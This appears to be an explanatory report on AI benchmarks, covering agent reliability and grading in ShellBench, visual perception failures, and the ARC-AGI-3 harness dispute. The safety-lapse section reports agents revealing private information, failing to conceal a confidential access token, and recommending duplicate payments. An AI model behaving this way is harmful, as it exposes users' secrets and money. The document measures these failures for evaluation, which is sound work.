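Astra had the best average, but it succeeded on all three attempts for fewer than half of the tasks. Its failures cluster on particular tasks here too, since three successes were twice as common as they would be if the attempts were independent. It failed all three attempts on about a quarter of the tasks, and its results varied on roughly another quarter. Retrying would therefore help with some tasks but not others.

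Raising reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest improved the top three models' scores by only between three and four points. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 19 points, while Gemini 4 Carbon lost four.

### How much of the failure comes from the grading?

The dinner task shows how strict the grading was. Agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed. In 331 attempts, the agent's only fault was not naming the files it should have. Nearly all of these answers would satisfy a user who just wanted to book a table, but this user had asked for the files, and without them it is harder to check whether the agent relied on the old listing.

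The grader, GPT-6.1 Sol, was itself one of the models in the test. People who graded a sample of its decisions on single requirements agreed with it 89.9% of the time, confirming 186 of 198 passes but only 64 of 80 fails. The two kinds of error have opposite effects on the overall pass rates, so they don't show whether those rates are too high or too low.

The grader was also inconsistent. Koc and colleagues had it mark the same 40 pieces of work repeatedly, and it gave six of them both a pass and a fail. So some of the variation between an agent's three attempts must come from the marking.

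Inconsistent marking can't be the whole explanation, because the same pattern appears in MacAgentBench, a test on Macs that uses a fixed script to check results. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) reports that the best set-up solved 85.2% of the tasks at least once in four attempts, but only 58.6% all four times. That gap of about 27 points is close to Astra's 26 in ShellBench.

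### Safety lapses

ShellBench also has safety requirements, which cover harmful or forbidden steps such as revealing private information. Agents broke at least one of them in 15.7% of all runs. The rate was 9.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 24.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the worst model on this measure. Even among runs that met every other requirement, about 10% failed on safety.

AI agents recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment in 40.3% of runs of a task about freight bills, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. In another task, about handing over a laptop, they failed to conceal a confidential access token for a bank upload in 18.6% of attempts.

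The highest failure rate was 79.5% of runs, on a task that required a plan to make sure somebody would collect a child from school. This rate is harder to interpret because answers that never mentioned the child also failed. Koc and colleagues acknowledge that several of the most-failed safety requirements partly measure whether the answer is complete. A parent would want to know about the omission, but it is a different fault from leaking a password. People also confirmed only 10 of the 17 safety failures they reviewed, which is some reason for caution.

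### How much the harness matters

Average pass rates for the models that ran in all five harnesses ranged only from 42.9% in Claude Code to 45.2% in OpenClaw. Model choice explained 95.7% of the variation in scores, and harness choice explained less than 0.5%. Much of that gap is because the test included some very weak models. Among the five best models, model choice explained 65.6% of the variation and harness choice 16.5%.

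A model's pass rate could vary considerably between harnesses. Meta's Muse Wonder Full passed 56.0% of its runs in a harness called Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in Pi but trailed it by 7.6 in Claude Code, which Anthropic makes. Small changes to the grading could also change the rankings. When Koc and colleagues dropped the requirements about naming sources and spotting outdated information, the Codex harness moved from fourth place to first.

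OpenClaw came first by only 0.01 points, so the ranking gives no real reason to prefer it to Pi. The lead author also works for the foundation behind OpenClaw.

The harness made a much larger difference in MacAgentBench. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 73.7% of the tasks on the first try in OpenClaw, but 39.2% when it had only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. Most of the advantage came from ready-made recipes for common chores. The advantage disappeared on tasks without a recipe, where most models did worse in OpenClaw than with the screen alone. ShellBench's harnesses all let agents work through a terminal and other software tools, and this similarity may be why their averages were so close.

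UA.News notes that the researchers did not test the harnesses inside consumer products such as Meta's Muse. Users of those products may therefore see quite different results from the same models.

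## Why do models that prove theorems misread pictures and spaces?

Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, and longer reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. The Claude models that missed floor switches in Pokémon had similar trouble. Part of the reason is how a picture reaches a language model, which can only work with sequences of vectors (lists of numbers).

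### How an image enters a language model

A multimodal model takes images, and sometimes sound or video, as well as text. The companies behind the leading models publish few details, but a common design in openly available ones works like this:

1. The software resizes the image or divides a large one into tiles. Suppose the result is 448 by 448 pixels.
2. It cuts the image into square patches. With patches of 14 by 14 pixels, there are 32 × 32 = 1,024 of them.
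3. Each patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers, for the red, green and blue of every pixel. The software multiplies them by a learned matrix to produce one vector per patch, and adds information about where in the image the patch was.
4. A neural network called a vision encoder lets the vectors influence one another, so that the vector for a patch of black rubber can come to represent part of a car's wheel.
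5. Many systems then merge each block of four neighbouring vectors into one to save computation, which leaves 256.
6. A small network converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for text tokens. The language model processes them together with the user's question and writes its answer one token at a time.

Fine detail can disappear in the first step. A building plan 4,032 pixels wide shrinks ninefold to fit into 448 pixels, so a line six pixels thick becomes thinner than one pixel and may fade into the background. More detail can be lost in the merging step, after which each vector covers 28 by 28 pixels.

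Rough position is easier to record than exact position. The model receives the location of each patch, but the path of an edge inside the patch is lost unless the encoder keeps it in the vector. Whether two circles touch can depend on a gap of a few pixels. Counting objects is hard in much the same way as counting the letters in "strawberry". One object can spread over many patches, and two small objects can share one, so the number of vectors doesn't indicate the number of objects.

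The encoder's training affects which details of a picture it keeps. Developers often train encoders to match pictures with captions from the web. To match a picture with "a dog on a beach", an encoder has to detect the dog and the beach, but it rarely has to count the dog's legs or measure its distance from the water.

### Circles, clocks and children's puzzles

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) made the weakness widely known. The researchers showed four leading models of the time very simple figures and asked, for example, whether two circles overlapped, how many times two lines crossed, or which letter in a word was circled. They expected people to answer every question correctly. The models averaged below 60%, although they did far better when the shapes were well apart.

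Analogue clocks became another popular test. On ClockBench, which appeared in September 2025, people read about 89% of the clocks correctly and the best model about 13%. By April 2026, leading models read clocks correctly about half the time, according to ScienceBlog's *2026 Report* (2026), a summary of Stanford University's annual AI Index. A clock face can show 720 different times to the minute, so a random guess would almost never be right, and the article is wrong to remark that flipping a coin would do just as well. Models were by then reading clocks far better than chance, but still much worse than most adults.

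In *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) make the most systematic comparison with people. To test abilities that children develop before or alongside language, they took about 100 example pictures from children's textbooks and tests of visual development, searched the web for similar ones, and discarded any that required much reading or cultural knowledge. Two experts had to agree on each answer. The final test has 388 questions of 22 types, such as finding a shape's shadow, following a line through a tangle and counting stacked blocks.

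Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best of the models, scored 49.7%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. These models all used their highest level of reasoning effort. When the task was to count blocks, some of them hidden behind others, the adults made no mistakes and no model scored above 20.5%.

Children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12 took a shorter version with 20 questions. Most of the leading models scored well below the average three-year-old, and Gemini scored about 20 percentage points, or four answers, below the six-year-olds. Because the test was so short and all the children came from one school population, the comparison with children is much less secure than the one with adults.

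Humanity's Sixth Sense, the Scale Labs test on which models' errors were almost all visual, uses video in nearly half of its questions. One question is whether a car will fit through the gap between parked cars. Others are about what a person in the scene intends to do, or who in a room has unspoken authority. According to *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал*, half of the 25 models tested scored 30.9% or less.

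These are the best model's scores on tests with a human comparison:

| Test | People | Best model | Date of the model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision | 94.1% | 49.7% (Gemini 3 Pro Preview) | January 2026 |
| ClockBench | about 89% | about 50% | April 2026 |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | 93.1% | 53.6% (GPT-6 Astra) | October 2026 |

Researchers build such tests around suspected weaknesses, so the scores are not typical of everything models do with pictures. The results in the first two rows also predate the newest models. But GPT-6 Astra was among the strongest models when it scored 53.6%, a few weeks after it almost completely solved a set of research-level mathematics problems.

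### Does the encoder lose the detail?

Researchers have proposed three main explanations. The simplest is that the encoder discards the detail before the language model gets it.

This account fits some pictures very well. In 2024, researchers built a test called MMVP from pairs of photographs that look clearly different to people but that a widely used encoder maps to almost the same vector. Multimodal models often failed to tell them apart. When two pictures produce nearly identical vectors, the language model has almost no information about how they differ, however long it reasons.

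The circles and crossing lines seem to be a different case. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to answer their questions from the encoder's output alone. The probe did well on questions that the complete models often got wrong, so the encoder had kept enough information and the language model failed to use it. Training on exactly those questions gave the probe a big advantage, but it could not have succeeded if the information had been missing.

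So the encoder does lose some differences, but a wrong answer about a picture is not enough to show that it has done so.

### Does expectation override the picture?

A language model has processed a great many sentences about dogs with four legs, and it may give the usual answer whatever the picture shows. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking models to count features in altered pictures of familiar things, such as an Adidas logo with four stripes instead of three, animals with an extra leg, and board games with changed layouts.

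The models, which included reasoning models such as o3, counted almost perfectly in the ordinary pictures but averaged about 17% accuracy in the altered ones. Telling them to check their answers made little difference. Removing the background raised accuracy by about 21 points, even though the stripes or legs were no easier to see. The background had apparently helped to trigger the usual answer.

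This is the cleanest of the experiments, because the two sets of pictures are about equally detailed and differ mainly in how familiar they are. Models made the same kind of mistake with the altered river-crossing puzzle. The picture experiment does not establish where the expectation enters, however. An image encoder trained on captions might already represent a five-legged dog as an ordinary dog, in which case the language model would not be overriding correct visual information.

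Expectations can also raise scores. MMMU is a popular exam with college-level questions about diagrams and photographs. Chen and his co-authors cite a 2024 finding that models could score 42.9% on it without receiving the pictures. A good result on such an exam is therefore weak evidence that a model can see. This may be why Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8% on MMMU but less than 50% on children's puzzles.

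### Can words describe a space?

Chen and colleagues favour a third explanation, that models lose visual information when they put it into words. People can compare two outlines or follow a line by eye without describing what they see, whereas a reasoning-trained model writes a description and then reasons from it.

In one example, three tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini 3 Pro described the cup's line turn by turn, around the left side and along the bottom, but switched to another line at a crossing. Its answer swapped the bins for the cup and the apple core. In another puzzle, the model had to find the piece that fitted a gap. It described one piece as having a "shoulder" and another as having a narrow "neck", but these words were too vague to distinguish the exact contours, so it picked the wrong piece.

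The scores give the idea some support. Models did comparatively well where a short rule describes the change from one picture to the next. Gemini and GPT-5.2 both got 67.9% on puzzles with logical patterns, and ByteDance's Doubao got 70% on rotated patterns. They did much worse at tracing mazes, where the best of what Chen and colleagues call the frontier models got 30%. A winding path loses detail when put into words, unlike a rule such as "turn it a quarter to the right".

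Reasoning has also brought smaller gains on visual tasks than in mathematics. On BabyVision, a large Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba scored 22.2% with extended reasoning and 19.5% without it. *Evaluation of Advanced AI Reasoning Capabilities in Chinese-Language Contexts* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared models on picture questions and olympiad problems. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, scored 90 out of 100 on the pictures and 11 on the olympiad problems. GPT-5 with reasoning scored 91 and 48.

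But those two models differ in more than reasoning, and the same study also has contrary results. Reasoning raised Grok 3's score on the picture questions by 16 points and its olympiad score by only four. Many of the picture questions were illustrated logic puzzles or school exam problems, such as a physics problem with a diagram of a track, and the hard part comes after the model has read the picture. Reasoning can help a lot with such questions even if it doesn't improve perception.

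The written explanations are also weak evidence of what went wrong inside the model. If the encoder had blurred the point where two lines cross, the model would probably have written the same confident description of the wrong route. Chen and colleagues interpret the explanations as the cause of the mistake, but the explanations could equally describe a mistake the model had already made.

Their drawing experiment was a better test of their explanation, but it gave the explanation little support. They gave 280 of the puzzles to image generators, which could mark the answer on the picture instead of describing it. Google's Nano Banana Pro did best with 18.3%, and none of the three generators solved a maze or connected a set of lines correctly. If words were the only obstacle, mazes should have been among the easiest puzzles to draw. However, the comparison is unfair to the explanation because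 the generators are different models and drawing a whole route correctly is harder than naming the exit.

The best-supported of the three explanations is that models answer with what is typical instead of what the image shows, and lost visual detail clearly causes some failures. The idea that words cannot fully describe a spatial arrangement is plausible for mazes and hidden blocks, but nobody has yet separated this effect from poor perception. The three causes can also combine. A model that loses the detail of a clock's hands is more likely to give a common time, and once it has written that time down, the rest of its reasoning builds on it.

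### Cropping and zooming

Each explanation suggests a different remedy, and if detail is missing the obvious one is to look more closely. A model with a zoom tool works as follows:

1. It processes the whole picture at low resolution and writes down the coordinates of the region it needs.
2. The harness cuts that region out of the original file and enlarges it.
3. The encoder processes the enlarged region as a new image, and the harness adds the resulting vectors to the model's context.
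4. The model continues its reasoning and can ask for another region.

A crop with a quarter of the building plan's width and height is 1,008 pixels wide, so it shrinks by a factor of only 2.25, while the full 4,032-pixel-wide plan shrinks by a factor of nine. The six-pixel line ends up almost three pixels thick, and the cropped region gets 16 times as many vectors as it did in the full plan.

OpenAI introduced this kind of reasoning with o3 in April 2025. The company reported that o3 scored about 96% on V*, a test of finding small objects in large photographs. Its earlier models had failed at least a quarter of the questions. Zooming suits V* because the only difficulty is the object's size.

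Cropping helps much less when the model doesn't know what to look for. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, cropping images to imitate focus had very little effect. A close-up of one person's face doesn't show whether that person has authority in a room, because that depends on how everyone else behaves towards them.

More looking isn't always better either. *VIALS-AA* (2026), from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, gives models 161 questions about scientific images, along with tools for running code and inspecting the pictures. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per question as GPT-6.1 Sol, but scored 60% to Sol's 59%. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64%, which is the share of questions (103 of 161) it answered correctly in all three attempts, so the score measures consistency as well as vision.

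### Measuring with code

A program can measure distances and count shapes exactly, so a model that writes one does not have to rely on its own visual estimates. For example, to count dark dots on a white page, the program loads the pixel values, marks every pixel darker than a chosen limit, groups the marked pixels that touch, and counts the groups.

Clocks show both why measurement helps and where it can fail. The hour hand moves 30° per hour and the minute hand 6° per minute. If a program finds the hour hand at 95° and the minute hand at 60°, measured clockwise from 12, then:

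- minutes = 60 / 6 = 10
- hours = 95 / 30 ≈ 3.17, or three hours and ten minutes

When a clock shows 3:10, the hour hand is at 95° and the minute hand is at 60°. If the model mixes up the hands, the contradiction reveals the mistake, because an hour hand at 60° means exactly two o'clock but a minute hand at 95° means almost 16 minutes past. A model that estimates angles by eye has to be accurate to about 3° to get the minute right.

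All this assumes that the program has found the hands. On a clean drawing, that takes a few lines of code. In a photograph with reflections, decorative numerals and a second hand, the model has to decide what each dark streak is, which again requires it to interpret the picture.

Epoch AI's furniture test gives the best evidence that models with such tools have improved. The institute assembled three pieces of IKEA furniture with deliberate mistakes and took 60 photographs at various stages. The model receives a photograph, the official manual, a zoom tool and a Python interpreter, and must say whether there is a mistake and at which step. The top model in November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 28%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 80% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 70%, according to IT之家's *让 AI 学会“挑刺”*.

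With 60 photographs, the ten-point gap between Astra and Fable could be luck, but the 52-point rise in ten months is too large for that. The rise is hard to reconcile with claims that models of this design have reached a fixed limit in visual reasoning. The scores don't show how much of it came from better vision and how much from better use of the tools.

The models' remaining errors had little to do with IKEA's complexity rating for the furniture. Photographs were harder to judge if the assembly mistake was subtle, the camera angle hid it, or assembly had continued long afterwards. Some models also had fixed expectations. Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen models nearly always assumed there was a mistake, while early Anthropic and OpenAI models often found nothing wrong. A zoom tool or a ruler doesn't correct these expectations.

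### Drawing and training

If models misread pictures because words cannot capture a spatial arrangement, a model could mark up the picture as it works. It might mark each block it has counted or colour the part of a line it has followed, as people do with a pencil, and then process the marked picture as a new image. A model can draw by writing code that adds lines at chosen coordinates or by using an image generator.

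The second method was still far from reliable in January 2026, as the generators' failure on mazes shows. Chen and colleagues found it more promising for puzzles answered by marking the picture. Nano Banana Pro found the odd one out in 35.4% of cases, better than several of the language models, though the two kinds of model were given different sets of questions and graded differently. Drawing through code is more exact, but the model has to supply the right coordinates, so any error in perception is repeated in the drawing.

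Reinforcement learning can improve both perception and tool use. The training loop is the same one that produced DeepSeek-R1, except that the questions include pictures, and the model can crop them and use code as it works on an answer. Developers can generate the pictures with a program that also supplies the correct answers.

OpenAI trained o3 to use its tools by reinforcement learning, so its V* score reflects that training as well as the zooming. MiMo-VL-7B-RL, a small open model from Xiaomi also trained with reinforcement learning, still scored only 15.1% on BabyVision.

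With pictures, as with mathematics, the method has nothing to reinforce when every attempt in a group fails. Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on one of BabyVision's line-following tasks, and a model in that position would need easier pictures first, or worked examples. A model can also give the correct answer without reading the picture correctly. If it always says a dog has four legs, it will be right on nearly every ordinary photograph, so training on ordinary photographs can strengthen an expectation that fails on altered ones.

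Even with tools and training, models still do worse than people. Flecto's *Agentic-MME* (2026) summarises a test of 418 tasks in which models transform images and search for information. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model in April, scored 56.3%, compared with 93.8% for people. No model scored above 23.0% on the hardest tasks. Some of those failures must come from searching rather than seeing, because the tasks require both.

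### Plans, scans and the 56.6% score

Google DeepMind and Artificial Analysis released a test of visual office work, the Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark (MKA), on 10 November 2026. Specialists from 83 occupations wrote its 200 tasks, each of which would take an experienced professional three to eight hours. In one, the agent receives plans of five floors of a building, plus its sections and elevations. It must check that the doors, windows and other elements match across the drawings, and prepare a presentation of the discrepancies with excerpts from the drawings as evidence. In another, it uses maps, height data and sunlight data to choose roofs in Nottingham for solar panels.

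The three highest scores were 56.6% for Claude Fable 5.2, 54.3% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 53% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Spider's Web's *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku*. The differences between them are small enough to be due to chance.

The 56.6% is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026) explains that each task comes with about 70 weighted yes-or-no checks. Some are basic checks that models should pass, and the others are harder ones meant to separate strong models. The headline score counts only the harder ones:

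score = weight of the harder checks passed / weight of all the harder checks

If a task had three harder checks with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the agent passed the first and last, it would score 70%. Fable's score of 56.6% therefore means that, on average, it passed a little over half of the harder checks by weight. It does not mean that Fable completed 56.6% of the projects correctly or misread 43.4% of the drawings. *Claude Fable 5.2 edges Gemini 4 Carbon on Google's benchmark* (Rijo, 2026), citing Google's technical paper, reports a score of 73.3% with the basic checks included.

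Neither figure measures how many of the reports a client could use. An agent could pass most of the checks on the building plans and still miss a door that opens onto a wall. Visual design also makes up a quarter of the weight across all the checks, so an agent can earn some marks just for neat presentation.

Another AI model, GPT-6 Luna, marks the work. In a trial on 50 tasks, it agreed with human specialists on 96.2% of individual checks, considerably better than the grader in ShellBench. Google built the test and competes in it, as it does with Humanity's First Exam, but here too a rival's model came first. Google emphasised cost in its announcement, and Carbon was much cheaper. Artificial Analysis put the average at $6.29 per task for Carbon and $31.97 for Fable.

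The score may depend less on seeing than the benchmark's purpose suggests. When the researchers removed Carbon's image-viewing tool and left it with code, it converted pictures into text characters, used image-recognition software and wrote extra scripts. Its score on the harder checks fell by 5.94 points, and it processed 85% more input tokens. If it normally scores about 54%, it kept nearly nine tenths of its score without looking at the images directly.

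Part of the reason must be that measuring with code worked. Another part is probably that many of the files contain text a program can extract, since 43% are PDFs and another 21% are spreadsheets or Word documents. The score fell further on medical images and other complex pictures, where an agent has little text to use.

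## Can reasoning models learn an unfamiliar task?

Developers can train a model on clocks or building plans until it reads them well, but they can't train it in advance for every task a user might bring. A new employee who has never seen a company's booking system learns it within days. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is the ability to learn new tasks, and that skill at a particular task is only its product.

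His reasoning is that developers can buy skill. With enough training data or enough hand-written rules, a program can reach almost any level at a fixed task such as chess, and its level then mostly reflects what its developers put in. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. If two systems reach the same skill on the same tasks, a simplified version of his formula is

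intelligence = average over tasks of [generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Priors are the knowledge a system starts with, experience is the practice it has had, and generalization difficulty is how much the task differs from that practice. If two students get the same exam mark, one after ten practice papers and the other after a thousand, the first is more intelligent by this definition. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a written dialogue about Chollet's paper, doubts that this efficiency is all people mean by intelligence, but accepts it as one sign of intelligence.

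### An ARC puzzle

To test the idea, Chollet created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and one hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule, but the rules use only basic notions such as objects, symmetry, and being inside or outside.

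Here is a made-up task in the same style, with two examples:

- A red cell is at the top of a black grid, and a grey cell is near the bottom of the same column. In the second grid, the red cell is directly above the grey one.
- A blue cell is at the left edge, and a grey cell is further right in the same row. In the second grid, the blue cell is directly to the left of the grey one.

The new grid has a green cell at the bottom and a grey cell near the top of the same column. The rule must be that the coloured cell moves towards the grey one until they touch, so the green cell moves up and stops just below the grey one. The first example alone would also fit the rule "coloured cells fall", which would leave the green cell where it is, but the blue cell moved sideways, which rules that out.

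### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

People need about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task, but for years the tasks were hard for programs. The winning program in a 2020 competition solved about 20% by trying combinations of hand-written operations. Chat models did badly. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that models without reasoning still do badly.

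In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75% on ARC-AGI at about $200 per task and 88% at more than $1,000 per task, according to the forum post *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). Less than a year later, Gemini 3 Pro also scored 75%, at about 49 cents per task.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but used rules with more steps. People take about five minutes per task. The best model scored 3.0% in May 2025. By December, ARC Prize had verified 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for a system that had Gemini 3 Pro revise its answers repeatedly. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 90.4% in July 2026, and OpenAI's own table for *GPT-6 Astra* lists 95.0%. Human test-takers averaged 60%, though at least some people can solve each task.

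By Chollet's definition, these scores are impressive only if the models had little practice at such puzzles. ARC Prize found a sign that at least one model, Gemini 3 Deep Think, had practised. It gave the model the grids as numbers, without mentioning ARC or which colour each number stood for, yet the model's reasoning called 3 green and 6 magenta, as ARC does. The test tasks are private, so this doesn't show that the model had memorised their answers. But a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and train on the correct workings, millions of times. The winners of the 2025 competition trained a small model on artificial puzzles and reached 24%.

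Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a program with no neural network that solved a modest 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public test tasks, for a tiny fraction of a cent each. This gives some support to the objection in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

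### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with 135 small games in March 2026. One is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The model receives each screen as text, a 64 by 64 grid of cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do or how to win, so it has to try things, notice what changes, guess the aim and plan how to reach it. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

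Only 25 of the games are public. The private ones are harder and mostly use different rules, so that practice on the public games should help less.

ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game and kept the game only if at least two finished every level. It bases its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games on this standard. OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public set.

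### How the score compares models with people

For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who finished it by the number of actions they took and uses the median as the human baseline. A model's score for the level is

S = (h / a)²

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the model took. Suppose people need 10 actions. A model that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 50 scores 4%. ARC Prize stops a run at five times the human number, so a slower model scores nothing. Squaring the ratio makes blind trial and error nearly worthless.

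Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last, for a total of 15. A model that finishes the first three levels at the human baseline and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 40%. If it needs twice as many actions on those levels, it scores 10%. A model can earn slightly more than full marks on a level by beating the baseline, but its score for the game can't exceed the weighted share of levels it finished. The final score is the average over all games.

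Thinking does not count as an action, so the score measures how many actions a model needs, not how much computation it uses. GPT-6 Astra's best run on the 55 semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models, cost about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game, before small bonuses.

### From 0.50% to 62.7%

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview initially had the best launch score, 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The human baseline was then the second-best of ten players. ARC Prize switched to the easier median baseline in April, and Claude Opus 4.6 led the revised table with 0.50%.

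Scores then rose very quickly. These are results on ARC Prize's own minimal harness:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Fable models | about 20% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The newsletter writer Alberto reports the second, third and fourth scores in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* and calls 7.8% both scandalously good and scandalously bad. In spring 2026, when the best models still scored below 1%, Chollet said any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Astra scored 62.7% in September.

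### The dispute over the harness

OpenAI's researchers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored badly on small puzzle games. They found that part of the reason was the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and kept only its moves and brief notes, so Sol had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves too.

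OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, replaces older history with a summary. With both on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

Chollet replied that testers could not use harnesses built for the benchmark, but could use general settings available to every customer if they reported the settings and the cost. He admitted that this created "a potential parity issue" between providers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

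ARC Prize tested Astra both ways. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning and uses the provider's own compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
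|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort made a large difference on the Standard harness and almost none on the Provider Adapter, which suggests that much of the extra reasoning went into rediscovering what the model had already worked out. But Astra did better on the Standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort, possibly because, without private reasoning, it did more of its working in the notes, which that harness keeps.

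The 62.7% figure is the right one for comparing Astra with other companies' models, though it also depends on how well Astra decides what to write down. The 99.9% figure is closer to what OpenAI's customers would get. It is probably also fairer for comparing Astra with people, who remember their own reasoning from one move to the next. On the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

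Much of the news coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had mistakenly made the same comparison. On 28 October, the news site EconoTimes (2026) was still reporting the same two results.

### How much did the harness do?

The harness accounts for the 37 points between Astra's two scores, but not for most of the rise since March. Astra scored 62.7% with a minimal harness that kept only notes. With OpenAI's two settings on, Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games, which are easier than the private games that Astra almost completely solved.

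A harness built for particular games can greatly raise a model's score. In one game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but in another the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize takes this as proof that such harnesses contain human strategies that don't transfer to other games.

Software companies have since reported near-perfect scores with weaker models. In *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3*, Strands Agents reports that score with Claude Opus 5 and credits its own harness. If it used the public games, the result is weak evidence of learning, because ARC Prize has published a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42 using manuals written by a GPT-5.6 agent that had already beaten the games. The manuals left Gemini much less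 to discover, and the benchmark is meant to test whether a player can discover the rules.

### Did developers train on similar games?

Claude Opus 5, the first Claude model that Anthropic developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, scored 20 times as high as Opus 4.8 on that benchmark. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this with Opus 5's much smaller improvement on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning. In a Witness game with common rules, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move, but in one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.

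As Ning says, training on the genre would produce this pattern, but Witness can't show what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize attributes the gain to stronger logical reasoning. Both explanations could be true, since practice on many invented games could teach a model to explore and test its guesses more sensibly.

Alternatively, the early models may already have been able to discover rules but had trouble with the grid. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public games with short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on ARC-AGI-3, finished every level of all five. Some of the original logic is spatial, so the text versions were not exact copies and may also have been easier. Still, part of the later improvement may have come from keeping better track of the grid's 4,096 cells.

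ARC Prize argues that reading the grid was not the obstacle, citing the Duke result. But the Duke harness let the model run Python code on its history, so success in one game doesn't show that the model could follow the grid unaided.

### Do models now adapt to novelty?

Memorized solutions can't easily explain Astra's results. ARC Prize keeps the test games private, though there is a small risk of leaks through the providers' systems. Astra also had to work out what the controls did in each game, and its notes show it doing so. In a game with extending and rotating parts, it invented a shorthand for their positions and wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2".

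Astra can learn the rules of a small new game in about as few moves as a person, or fewer, when it has a memory of its own reasoning. That is a real change from early 2026. It is less clear whether Astra is efficient in Chollet's sense, because his formula also counts a system's earlier practice. ARC-AGI-3 counts only the moves made in the game, and OpenAI has not disclosed how many similar games, if any, Astra trained on. The games are also more clearly defined than most new jobs, with fixed rules and a definite way to win. This is one reason ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

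A developer could answer much of the question about training by training two versions of a model, one with ARC-like games and one without, and testing both on the private set. Outsiders can run a weaker test by writing games in a format no developer has seen and comparing old and new models on them. If Astra's lead over Sol shrank on these games, as Opus 5's lead did on Witness, the likely reason would be practice with the ARC format.

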